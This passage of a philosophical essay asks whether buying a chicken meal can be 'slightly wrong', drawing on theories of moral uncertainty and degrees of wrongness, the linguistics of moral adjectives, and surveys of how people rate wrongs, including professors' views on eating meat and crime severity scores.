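If the friend thinks the purchase is slightly wrong, she must believe that the buyer has a duty to the bird, or at least concerning it, that outweighs the buyer's pleasure and any permission to favour herself. She must also believe that the duty is weak or only slightly outweighs them. If she thinks the purchase is bad but permitted, she must believe that the bird's pain gives the buyer more reason to choose the curry than the buyer's pleasure gives her to choose the chicken, but that the buyer may still choose the chicken. She then has to explain why this is permitted, since the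 buyer gives up so little by choosing the curry.

One explanation is that the buyer is too distant from the harm. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Harman argues that we have a moral reason not to be a joint cause of a bad outcome. If Budolfson is right that the purchase hardly affects any bird, this may be the main reason against it, and such a reason could plausibly make the purchase a mistake without making it wrong. If each purchase causes hours of pain on average, it is harder to see why the friend couldn't insist.

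She might say instead that birds have no claims on us, so nobody can insist on anything for their sake. But then nobody could insist that a farmer stop watching the football to see to his hen's broken leg, and most people would think that a neighbour could.

Or she might say that what people eat is their own business. This is true in the sense that nobody may take the buyer's food away or force her to eat something else, but it doesn't show that her choice is permissible. We also may not cover someone's mouth to stop them from insulting a child, and the insult is still impermissible.

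## A small wrong or a small chance of a grave one

Someone who calls the chicken meal slightly wrong may think that buying it is probably innocent but could be dreadful, and settle on a verdict in between. This looks like a mistake, since a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a flood doesn't predict a slight flood. But averaging possible wrongs makes sense in some cases, and in those cases degrees of wrongness have a practical use.

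### Choosing an act that is certainly wrong

The philosopher Donald Regan described such a case in 1980, and Gustafsson uses it to explain why degrees of wrongness matter. You have three options, and the world is in one of two states, which you think are equally likely.

| Option | In the first state | In the second state |
|---|---|---|
| First | Very minor wrong | Very minor wrong |
| Second | Major wrong | Right |
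| Third | Right | Major wrong |

A conscientious person would choose the first option, although it is certain to be wrong and each of the others has an even chance of being right.

Frank Jackson's well-known version is about a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes two senses in which Jill "ought" to do something. She ought to prescribe the drug that cures him in light of all the facts, but drug A in light of what she knows. If she did whatever was most likely to be right in the first sense, she would prescribe B or C, taking an even chance of killing him to cure a minor complaint.

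Peter Graham suggested that a conscientious person minimises expected serious wrongness. She multiplies each degree of wrongness an act might have by its probability and adds up the results. *Variations on Some Rossian Themes* (Olsen 2015) applies this calculation to Jill's choice among three drugs. Giving drug A is certain to be wrong to degree 10, so it scores 10. Giving drug B or drug C is equally likely to be wrong to degree 100 or not wrong at all, so each scores 50.

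Anyone who relies on this reasoning needs at least rough sizes for wrongs, because a ranking from least to most wrong isn't enough. Suppose drug A would leave the patient in a coma for most of his life, and prescribing it is wrong to degree 90. That is still less wrong than killing him, so the ranking hasn't changed. But 90 is more than 50, so Jill should now gamble on B or C.

Consequentialists who measure wrongness by shortfall don't need a new rule. In each possible state, the best option is worth the same whichever act Jill chooses, so the act with the highest expected value always has the smallest expected shortfall. Graham's suggestion adds more for people who measure an act's wrongness by the duty it breaks.

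Philosophers disagree about what the sum shows. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, gives a qualified defence of the view that only the facts settle whether an act is wrong. On this view, if Chen turns on a light to help a friend find her wallet, and someone has secretly wired the switch to a bomb that kills twenty people, Chen acts wrongly but blamelessly. Jill also does something slightly wrong by prescribing drug A, though a conscientious person would do the same. Olsen instead uses the sum to define a second kind of rightness, relative to the agent's evidence, and in that sense Jill acts rightly.

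So suppose a person is 90% sure that buying the chicken meal is innocent and 10% sure that it is a grave wrong. She shouldn't call it slightly wrong in light of the facts, because she is certain that it is either innocent or gravely wrong. At most, she can call it slightly wrong given what she knows.

### When morality leaves a choice

Graham's rule has difficulty with acts that are permitted but not required. Hurka notes in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* that Seth Lazar raised this objection using self-defence and supererogation.

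Suppose a man runs at you with what looks like a knife. If he is trying to kill you, neither killing him nor letting him kill you is wrong. If he is an actor rehearsing a scene, killing him is gravely wrong. Letting him reach you therefore has an expected wrongness of zero, while killing him has more than zero unless you are certain he is trying to kill you. So the rule forbids you to defend yourself even when you are 99% sure.

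In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar explains the trouble by distinguishing reasons that *justify* an act from reasons that *require* it. You may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two, and you may save your son from one trolley instead of saving ten strangers from another. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley towards two people. These judgements would be inconsistent if every reason had a single strength, because saving your son would outweigh saving ten people, which would outweigh not killing two. Lazar answers that saving ten people can justify killing two without requiring you to let your son die.

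Lazar proposes that you may do less than the expected best if every better act would require an unreasonable sacrifice from you, or would be better only because it benefits you. In *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility* (2019), he therefore prefers to weigh the possible reasons for and against an act by their probabilities, instead of weighing the possible verdicts on it.

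The difference matters for the chicken meal because hardly anyone thinks having the curry could be wrong. Under the simple rule, even a one-in-a-million doubt about chickens would forbid buying one. On Lazar's proposal, the buyer must have the curry only if it is better on balance, given the probabilities, and giving up the chicken isn't an unreasonable sacrifice. Her doubt and the gravity of the possible wrong must together outweigh the pleasure she would lose.

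### Doubts about morality itself

Jill is unsure of a fact about drugs, whereas the buyer may know exactly how chickens live and feel and still doubt how much their pain counts. Andrew Sepielli argues that here too the stakes matter as well as the probabilities. Suppose you are 60% sure of a view on which act A is right and act B is wrong to degree 10, and 40% sure of a rival view on which B is right and A is wrong to degree 100. You should do B, because its expected wrongness is 6 and A's is 40, even though A is more likely to be right.

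Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, identifies the main difficulty as comparing the sizes of moral differences across moral views. A utilitarian thinks you must push one person in front of a train to stop it from hitting five, and a Kantian thinks you must not. It is hard to say whether letting the five die is as bad on the utilitarian's view as killing the one is on the Kantian's.

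One proposal is to give every view an equal say by treating the best option in a situation as equally good on each view and the worst as equally bad. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, rejects it, partly because it makes the ranking of two acts depend on which other acts are available. Suppose a man is 60% sure that he ought to eat the chicken his host has cooked, because refusing would be a discourtesy, wrong to degree 1. He is 40% sure that eating it is wrong to degree 80. With only these two options, the proposal treats the discourtesy and the grave wrong as equally bad, so he should eat the chicken. Now add the option of burning down the host's house, which is wrong to degree 100 on both views. Refusing now counts as only a hundredth as bad as the worst option on the first view, while eating counts as four-fifths as bad on the second,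 so he should refuse. But whether he could burn down the house should not affect whether he ought to eat the chicken.

Comparisons are easier within a single theory. Hurka suggests that his mixed measure, which counts both the strength of a broken prohibition and the gap, favours obeying prohibitions under moral uncertainty. Suppose a doctor can save nineteen people by killing one. He thinks it equally likely that he must kill if this saves more than eighteen people and that he may kill only if it saves at least twenty. If the lower threshold is correct, refusing is a wrong of size 1. If the higher one is correct, killing is a wrong of size 1 on the gap view and 10.5 on a mixed view that weights both factors equally. On the gap view he could choose either option. On the mixed view he shouldn't kill unless he is more than about 91% sure of the lower threshold.

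This tilt would matter to a guest torn between a possible duty not to eat a bird and a duty not to hurt his host. It makes little difference to the buyer in the standard case, who has only her own pleasure to weigh against the possible duty.

### Two people who agree on the average

Suppose the vet is certain that chickens suffer and that their pain counts a tenth as much as a person's. The engineer is 90% sure that chickens feel nothing, but thinks that if they do feel pain, it counts as much as ours. Suppose also, as before, that one meal causes 3.7 hours of disabling pain if chickens can feel it, and that the extra pleasure of eating chicken is worth five minutes of a person's pain.

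| | Vet | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the harm exceeds the pleasure | 100% | 10% |
| Excess harm if it does | 17 minutes | 217 minutes |
| Excess harm on average | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |

If they decide by the averages, they should make the same choices. Both should have the curry, and both should buy the chicken if it would give them pleasure worth half an hour of pain.

But some people think we should give a small chance of something terrible more weight than it gets in an average. Lazar imagines a villain who makes you either toss a coin or roll a die, and will kill both Alf and Betty if you refuse. If the coin lands heads he kills them both, and if it lands tails he kills neither. If you roll the die, he kills Alf on an even number and Betty on an odd one. The average number of deaths is one either way, but a cautious person would roll the die to make sure they don't both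 die. Lazar thinks we should be more cautious when the worst case is very bad. On this view, the engineer has more reason than the vet to order the curry.

The engineer's risk also doesn't even out over time, because the answer to his doubt is the same for every purchase. A buyer who has a small chance of making a farm raise another block of birds faces a fresh chance with each purchase, so that risk does even out. After sixty years of eating an average amount of chicken, the engineer has probably hurt nothing, but there is a 10% chance that he has caused more than five years of disabling pain that matters as much as ours.

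The vet should feel a little guilty if she buys the chicken, and she knows why. If birds feel nothing, the engineer has hurt no one, though he may deserve blame for taking the risk, like a drunk driver who gets home safely. If he later learns that birds do feel pain, it would be strange for him to feel only the mild guilt he felt when he doubted it. Lazar thinks, however, that doubt can make the wrong itself smaller. In his view, a soldier who kills an innocent person does something worse if the victim was very likely innocent, because taking the larger risk shows greater disrespect. If that applies to birds, the engineer's purchase is less wrong than the same purchase by someone who shared his values and had no doubts, but it could still be more than slightly wrong.

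They also have different reasons to find out more. Research on whether birds feel pain could change the engineer's mind but not the vet's, because she already believes that they do. If he has been buying the chicken, a reliable answer would prevent, on average, harm equivalent to about 22 minutes of a person's pain per meal. At 21 birds a year and ten meals to a bird, that comes to 76 hours a year. If he calls the meal slightly wrong because he isn't sure, but has never spent an evening reading about the question, he isn't taking his doubt seriously.

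### Giving animals the benefit of the doubt

Some philosophers think doubt alone is enough to make eating animals wrong. Tom Regan (not the author of the three-option case) argued that humans and many animals have rights because they are "subjects-of-a-life", beings who are aware of what happens to them and to whom it matters. He limited his firmest claims to normal mammals at least a year old. This leaves out chickens and most pigs, which farmers usually slaughter before that age. He argued for giving such animals the benefit of the doubt.

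Regan called this caution "not unreasonable". Bass (2016), in *The Benefit of Regan's Doubt*, argues that it is unreasonable not to be cautious. If there is a reasonable chance that an act is seriously wrong, and no reasonable chance that morality requires it, we ought not to do it. Bass adapts an example from John Noonan. You are shooting at a target in the woods when some leaves stir near it. If there is a one in five chance that a person moved them rather than the breeze, you obviously may not shoot.

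Bass then gives five arguments that eating meat is seriously wrong. Three are that it damages the environment, uses grain that could feed hungry people, and harms the eater's health and so burdens others. The fourth is that no morally important difference between all humans and all other animals would let us eat animals but not humans. The fifth is that eating meat causes great harm unnecessarily. Even if each argument has only a 10% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bass aims to establish a 25% chance, and thinks no one could reasonably ignore a one in four chance of doing something seriously wrong.

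The figure of 41% depends on the arguments being independent, as Bass acknowledges. They aren't entirely independent, since anyone who thinks that animals don't matter will reject both of the last two. It is also doubtful that all five would show a *serious* wrong, especially for a chicken meal. Eating something slightly unhealthy, for example, is not a serious wrong against the health service. If only the last two arguments show a serious wrong, and they are independent, the chance of a serious wrong falls to 19%. That is below Bass's target, but about the same as the chance that Noonan's shooter will hit someone.

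If Bass is right, a person who calls the meal slightly wrong because she has some doubts probably understates how wrong it is. Firing into the bushes with a one in five chance of killing someone is more than slightly wrong. Risking a wrong is only slightly wrong if the chance is very small or the wrong isn't very grave.

### How much caution would forbid

The obvious reply is that we could never get through a day if we avoided every act that might be seriously wrong. Lazar notes that people who drive to the shops for chocolate put others at a low risk of substantial harm for a trivial gain. Many people also find it at least somewhat plausible that spending money on holidays is gravely wrong when the money could save lives. If it is reasonable to suspect this, Bass's principle forbids holidays too, since hardly anyone thinks we are required to take them.

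Bass sets aside trivial chances, which excludes the risks of most drives to the shops. But Lazar points out that if we ignore every chance below some threshold, our verdict will depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Five independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being sound, may look negligible one by one, yet the chance that at least one is sound is nearly 5%. And if we ignore no chances at all, tiny probabilities of enormous wrongs may dominate every decision.

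A better amendment takes account of how much we lose by being cautious. Noonan's shooter loses one shot, and the drunk driver has to pay for a taxi. But a person loses a great deal if she gives up every luxury because she might be obliged to. If the precaution we owe depends on how likely the wrong is, how grave it is and how much we lose by avoiding it, the principle no longer forbids nearly everything. This doesn't help the buyer much, because she gives up so little by having the curry. She wouldn't be obliged to order it because of a one-in-a-million doubt, but she plausibly would be if there were a 10% chance of a grave wrong.

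Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects moral caution for a different reason. In one example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 10% persuaded by a speaker who says that teaching women to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, caution implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks Bob plainly should teach her, and that Sue could rightly resent him if he didn't.

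A defender of caution can say that Bob's 10% is unreasonable. Olsen's version uses the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, and nothing Bob has heard is much evidence that women shouldn't drive. But this reply makes it harder to use caution to avoid taking sides in moral disagreements, because we have to decide which moral doubts are reasonable.

Harman's deeper objection is that if what we should do depended on our moral beliefs, someone certain of a monstrous moral view would be blameless for acting on it, which she thinks is false. Sepielli, in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, maintains that in some sense what is right still depends on how probable various moral views are. The doctor who can save nineteen people seems to need guidance based on these probabilities, and telling him to act on whichever threshold is correct doesn't help much.

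Harman accepts that people should be cautious when they are unsure of the facts. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise at a shooting range, but there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot, because she might kill someone. The engineer, who doubts whether birds feel pain, is in much the same position, so he can't use Harman's objection as an excuse for ignoring his doubt.

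Harman also describes Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s who is 90% sure that he must beat the people he enslaves and 10% sure that it is deeply wrong. He should stop, but in Harman's view his 10% doubt is not the reason. If a buyer knows that the birds suffer and doubts only whether their suffering matters much, being 90% sure that it doesn't can't make her purchase less wrong. If their suffering does matter much, she should have ordered the curry, however confident she was.

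## How people grade wrongs in speech and in surveys

A rule that tells Jill to weigh a small certain wrong against a chance of a large one works only if wrongness comes in degrees. The same is true of the measures based on shortfall and on broken duties. Defenders of these views can appeal to ordinary speech, where "slightly wrong" is a familiar phrase. People understand what it means to say that reading a neighbour's postcards is slightly wrong. But "wronger" sounds like a mistake, and Hurka uses "more seriously wrong" instead. Linguists have tests for the kind of scale associated with a word, and researchers have asked many thousands of people to rate acts on a scale of wrongness.

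### What "slightly" does to a word

An adjective is gradable if things can have more or less of the property it names. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, apply the standard tests for such words to "ethical", "cruel", "despicable" and others. The tests separate relative adjectives from absolute ones. "Tall" is relative because it applies to anything above some middle point on the scale of height, and that point moves with the context. "Full" and "dirty" are absolute because an end of the scale determines when they apply. A glass is full when it can't hold any more, and a shirt is dirty if it has any dirt on it.

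We can tell the two kinds of adjective apart by the sentences they allow. It makes sense to say that Maria is tall but could be taller, or that she is taller than Tom although she isn't tall. It makes no sense to say that a glass is full but could be fuller, unless "full" means "nearly full", or that a shirt is dirtier than a jacket although the shirt isn't dirty.

On most of these tests, moral words behave like "tall". An act can be despicable but less despicable than it might have been. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz also accept the sentence "Eating animals is not cruel, although it has some degree of cruelty", which would be a contradiction if "cruel" worked like "dirty".

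Other tests suggest the opposite. People say "slightly dirty" but not "slightly clean", and likewise "slightly unethical" but not "slightly ethical". We also can't easily change the standard for a moral word by naming a comparison group. "Tall for a five-year-old" is normal English, but "generous for a miser" suggests that the act wasn't generous.

Faroldi and Soria Ruiz conclude that moral adjectives are probably relative, with a standard that stays the same across comparison groups. They explain "slightly" by comparing "unethical" with "sick". A person can be sick in several respects, such as blood pressure or cholesterol, and they take "slightly sick" to mean sick in some respect. "Slightly unethical" would then mean unethical in some respect.

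This can't be the whole explanation. A man with a failing heart and nothing else wrong with him is not slightly sick. A kidnapper who feeds his victim well and keeps every promise he makes to her is unethical in only some respects, but he isn't slightly unethical. Whether "slightly" applies must also depend on how bad things are in the respect that matters. Still, someone who calls the chicken meal slightly unethical may only mean that there is something unethical about it, which is close to calling it wrong pro tanto.

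It sounds contradictory to say that taking the stapler was more wrong than taking the pen, although it wasn't wrong to take the stapler. So "wrong" seems more like "dirty" than like "tall". But if any moral consideration against an act made it wrong, giving a cat a painful injection would be slightly wrong, and it isn't. Hurka's comparison of being wrong with being over six feet tall explains both facts. A woman who is further over six feet than her sister must be over six feet herself, and someone can be slightly over six feet. Yet a person can have a great deal of height without being over six feet, just as an act can have a good deal against it without being wrong.

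The grammar of "slightly wrong" therefore gives no reason to think the phrase is confused. But it doesn't show that any act is slightly wrong, just as the grammar of "slightly haunted" doesn't show that any house is slightly haunted.

### Whether right and wrong come in degrees

Peterson, who holds that some acts are partly right and partly wrong, argues that if nearly all competent speakers sincerely and persistently use "right" and "wrong" as matters of degree, this is good evidence that the words mean something that comes in degrees. To see whether they do, he surveyed 715 students in engineering ethics classes at Texas A&M University in 2019, another 578 in 2020, and 182 Americans who had voted in the 2016 election. In one set of questions, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that various things come in degrees. The table gives the average answers.

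| What comes in degrees | Students, 2019 | Students, 2020 | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Moral rightness and wrongness | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Scientific evidence | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Facts in science | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Truth in mathematics | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

People evidently think morality is more like colour than like arithmetic. It is harder to say what they were agreeing to, because the statement about morality combined three claims: that rightness and wrongness come in degrees, that the boundary between them isn't always sharp, and that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. People could agree because of the first claim if they think murder is worse than car theft, or because of the second if they can't say exactly when a noisy party becomes wrong. Only the third claim is Peterson's own view.

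Other questions come closer to testing it. One was about lying when a lie would have the best consequences. In every survey, the most popular answer was that such a lie is sometimes right to some degree but also wrong to some degree. This was the choice of 88% of the first group of students, 75% of the second and 59% of the voters, though the number of possible answers also rose from four to six. Most people gave a similar answer about breaking the speed limit in an emergency.

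Peterson also described particular acts to the first group of students. The table gives the share who called each act "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree".

| Act | Partly right, partly wrong |
|---|---|
| A captain lies to his passengers about an engine failure to prevent panic | 71.5% |
| Adam speeds to get his wife, who is in severe pain, to hospital | 69.3% |
| Josh falsely tells a colleague that he likes her web page | 62.9% |
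| Miriam speeds because traffic has made her late for a flight | 43.0% |
| John gets a job by lying about his qualifications | 6.0% |

About 91% said that John's lie was simply wrong. This is consistent with Peterson's view, since he doesn't claim that every act is partly right. Only 4% of this group treated "right" and "wrong" as all-or-nothing on every question.

None of this bears directly on whether an act can be slightly wrong. The students who called John's lie wrong would surely have agreed that it was less wrong than armed robbery, but the question gave them no way to say so. In the second survey, Peterson included an answer modelled on Hurka's view that some acts are more seriously wrong or more importantly right than others, and no more than 5.8% chose it. But the question was about beneficial lies, and someone who thinks that some of these lies are right and others wrong has no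 particular reason to choose an answer about seriousness.

The results also depend on how the question is asked. Peterson told some of the voters about Anouska, who exaggerates the benefits of a COVID vaccine to get her 80-year-old father to take it. When people chose from a list of answers, 46.5% said that her act was right to some degree and wrong to some degree, but 16.1% said something similar when they wrote their own answers, such as "a little right and a little wrong". Peterson suggests that the list may have helped people to express a thought they already had. It may also have given them a thought they wouldn't otherwise have had.

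A rival explanation is that people wanted to record that there were reasons both for and against the act. Adam's speeding endangered other drivers and spared his wife some pain, and a person can believe both and still be sure he was right to speed. Peterson replies that if people had been thinking of separate aspects of an act, more of them would have said that they didn't know or couldn't assess it. That isn't obvious, because someone can see a reason against an act without being unsure how to judge it.

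Peterson's own data give the rival explanation some support. For half of the voters, he rewrote the answers to acknowledge reasons for and against the act before giving a verdict "on balance". The share who called Adam's speeding a bit right and a bit wrong fell from 49.5% to 12.6%, and for the captain's lie it fell from 55.8% to 19.5%. Apparently, most people no longer needed a mixed verdict to express the conflicting reasons once the answers mentioned them. But for John's lie, the share rose from 10.5% to 27.6%, which this explanation doesn't predict. Peterson has no obvious explanation for the pattern either.

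Miriam is the closest of these people to the buyer in the standard case, because she breaks a rule for her own sake. Fewer people thought her act partly right than thought so of the acts of Adam, Josh or the captain, and about twice as many called it wrong. The buyer has an even weaker excuse than Miriam, who is about to miss an international flight. So people who think there is a rule against buying the chicken might well call the purchase simply wrong, as people did with John's act, and leave open how serious it is.

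Even a unanimous survey of this kind could show only how people use the words. The way people use "heavy" shows that weight comes in degrees, but not how much a particular suitcase weighs. Similarly, even if everyone agreed that some acts are slightly wrong, eating the chicken meal might still be seriously wrong or not wrong at all.

### Where professors put eating meat

Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed American professors about eating meat and other kinds of conduct, so the responses can be compared. Each cell in the table gives the figures for ethicists, other philosophers and other professors, in that order. On the survey's nine-point scale, 3 means "somewhat morally bad" and 5 means neutral.

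| Conduct | Share who rated it bad | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Not consistently answering students' emails | 83%, 83%, 85% | 3.4, 3.4, 3.1 |
| Not speaking to one's mother at least monthly | 73%, 74%, 71% | 3.4, 3.7, 3.3 |
| Having no organ-donor mark on one's driving licence | 60%, 56%, 42% | 4.0, 4.1, 4.4 |
| Regularly eating the meat of mammals | 60%, 45%, 19% | 4.0, 4.2, 4.7 |

Fewer people objected to eating meat than to ignoring emails, but the two groups of objectors gave similar ratings. Assuming nearly everyone who didn't mind ignoring emails chose 5, those who did mind averaged about 3, as did those who objected to eating meat. Schwitzgebel's own opinion is typical. He thinks eating meat is slightly bad, on a par with driving a car that burns a lot of petrol or somewhat neglecting students' emails, and he admitted to eating it himself.

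An animal advocate will find this comparison grotesque, but the question was about eating the meat, not running a farm. A professor who answered 3 might still think the farms are appalling. She might also have been thinking of the climate, or of an animal that lived well. The survey left out factory farming on purpose, because the researchers feared such distinctions would confuse people.

The scale also makes small differences hard to interpret. The survey's first question, about stealing $1,000 from a house where one is a guest, was meant partly to give people a fixed point at the bad end. But 96% rated the theft 1 or 2, which left almost no room to rate murder lower, so the steps on the scale can't all be the same size. If someone rates eating meat 3 and the theft 1, we know they think eating meat is less bad, but not how much less.

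People also used the scale differently. About 92% of the professors outside philosophy gave the theft the lowest possible score, compared with 74% of the ethicists and 65% of the other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Rust suspect that philosophers, who often discuss hypothetical murders, were saving the lowest score for something worse, and don't think philosophers are more lenient about theft. They therefore put more weight on whether people called an act bad, neutral or good than on small differences between averages.

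Whether people do something is an uncertain guide to how bad they think it is. Of those who rated eating mammals as bad, 27% had eaten one at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of the rest. None of the twelve professors who called it very bad had done so. People who object mildly may give in fairly often, as they do with other small wrongs, but it could also be that people who happen to eat little meat find it easy to condemn. Some people probably also misreported what they ate. Of those who claimed to eat mammals at only one meal a week, 21% said they had done so the evening before, though at most one in seven would have if their claims were accurate.

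Emails are a warning against reading much into such figures. The researchers sent the professors three messages that seemed to come from students. Professors who thought it bad to ignore such messages answered 63% of them, and those who didn't think so answered 61%. An objection that scored around 3 therefore went with much less meat-eating but made no visible difference to emails. So how often people do a thing doesn't seem to be a reliable guide to how wrong they think it is. Among women philosophers born in 1960 or later, 81% rated eating mammals as bad, but 38% had eaten one the evening before, about the same as everyone else. (There were fewer than thirty of these women, so the exact figures don't mean much.)

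Opinions about meat also vary far more between countries than opinions about theft. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 368 professors in mainland China. As in America, nearly everyone put stealing at the bottom of the scale, and ignoring students' emails averaged between 3.1 and 3.5. But only five of the 368 rated eating mammals as bad. The averages were all on the good side of neutral, at 5.4 for ethicists, 5.7 for other philosophers and 6.0 for the rest. Only 8% of the professors they wrote to took part, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, since the answers about emails were similar to those in America. Hou and colleagues suggest that eating meat is generally not a moral issue in Chinese culture.

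This doesn't show that either group is right. If an American finds that her mild objection to eating animals is common among her colleagues but almost unknown in Xi'an, her upbringing probably influenced both the objection and its mildness. A culture that has eaten animals for centuries could well produce people who see that something is wrong with it but not how wrong it is.

Hou and colleagues added a question about often breaking appointments without a good reason. Chinese professors gave this an average rating of between 2.1 and 2.5, noticeably worse than ignoring students' emails. Philosophers' stock example of a trivial wrong is a broken lunch date, and perhaps they have taken it a little too lightly, though the survey asked about breaking appointments often rather than once.

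### How many times worse

To measure *how much* worse one wrong is than another, we need a ratio scale, like the one for length, on which one thing can measure twice as much as another. The nine-point scale of badness isn't a ratio scale, since an act rated 2 isn't twice as bad as one rated 4.

The largest attempt to make a ratio scale for wrongdoing concerned crime. Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues (1985), in *National Survey of Crime Severity*, report a survey that gave respondents no upper limit, so that they could assign any number they liked to an offence. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which published it, says that 60,000 American adults took part in 1977. Interviewers told them to suppose that stealing a bicycle parked in the street had a seriousness of 10, and to give 20 to a crime that seemed twice as serious. Each person rated 25 crimes from a list of 204, and the researchers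 converted the answers into a single set of scores. (The 10 for the bicycle was only a starting point for respondents, and doesn't belong to the final scores.)

| Offence | Score |
|---|---|
| Planting a bomb in a public building that kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| The same, killing one person | 43.9 |
| Shooting a robbery victim dead when he struggles | 43.2 |
| Stealing property worth $10,000 from outside a building | 10.9 |
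| The same, worth $1,000 | 6.9 |
| The same, worth $10 | 1.7 |
| Playing truant from school | 0.2 |

The order is mostly what one would expect, and people broadly agreed on it. The researchers thought some oddities arose because nobody rated all 204 crimes. For example, a bomb that slightly injured one person was rated worse than one that slightly injured twenty. More strangely, beating someone with one's fists scored 7.3 when the victim needed no medical treatment and 6.9 when he had to go to hospital.

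The order in which people rank wrongs is easier to believe than the size of the differences between their ratings. They rate killing twenty people with a bomb as only about 1.6 times as serious as killing one, and stealing a thousand times as much money as only about six times as serious. If they judged chicken meals the way they judged stolen money, a year's worth would seem only about four times as bad as one. One explanation is that people find it hard to keep multiplying, so they choose numbers that feel large enough. This is simpler than concluding that the seriousness of a wrong really grows this slowly with the harm.

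We can test the scores by using them in the calculation Graham recommends, which multiplies the seriousness of a possible wrong by its probability. A 3% chance of shooting a robbery victim dead comes to 1.3, less than the 1.7 for certainly stealing something worth $10. By this calculation, someone who had to choose between them should risk the killing. Hardly anyone would accept that, presumably including the people who gave the scores.

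The seriousness of a wrong doesn't seem to be the sum of its parts either. Taking $1,000 instead of $10 adds 5.2 points to the rating of a theft from outside a building, but only 0.3 to that of a robbery at gunpoint in which nobody gets hurt. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz argue on more abstract grounds that moral adjectives can't always have a ratio scale, because some cases are not additive the way lengths are. If they are right, a philosopher who says one duty is twenty times as strong as another is using a convenient model that may fail when someone adds several considerations together.

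The crime scores also record the attitudes of their time. Two people who willingly engaged in a homosexual act scored 1.3, which is higher than being drunk in public. Having no home and no visible means of support scored 0.3. Each act on the list was illegal in at least one state, and the survey asked how serious it was, not whether it was wrong. Few people would now say that being homeless is a very small wrong. (The list includes a shopkeeper who sells large eggs as extra-large, at 1.9, but no offence against the hens.)

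A low score for eating chicken would be just as hard to interpret. The survey averaged its answers by multiplying them together and taking a root. Suppose nine people think eating a chicken lunch is innocent and give it a token score of 1, while a tenth thinks it is an atrocity and gives it 100. The average is about 1.6, which looks like a minor wrong, although none of the ten thinks it is one.
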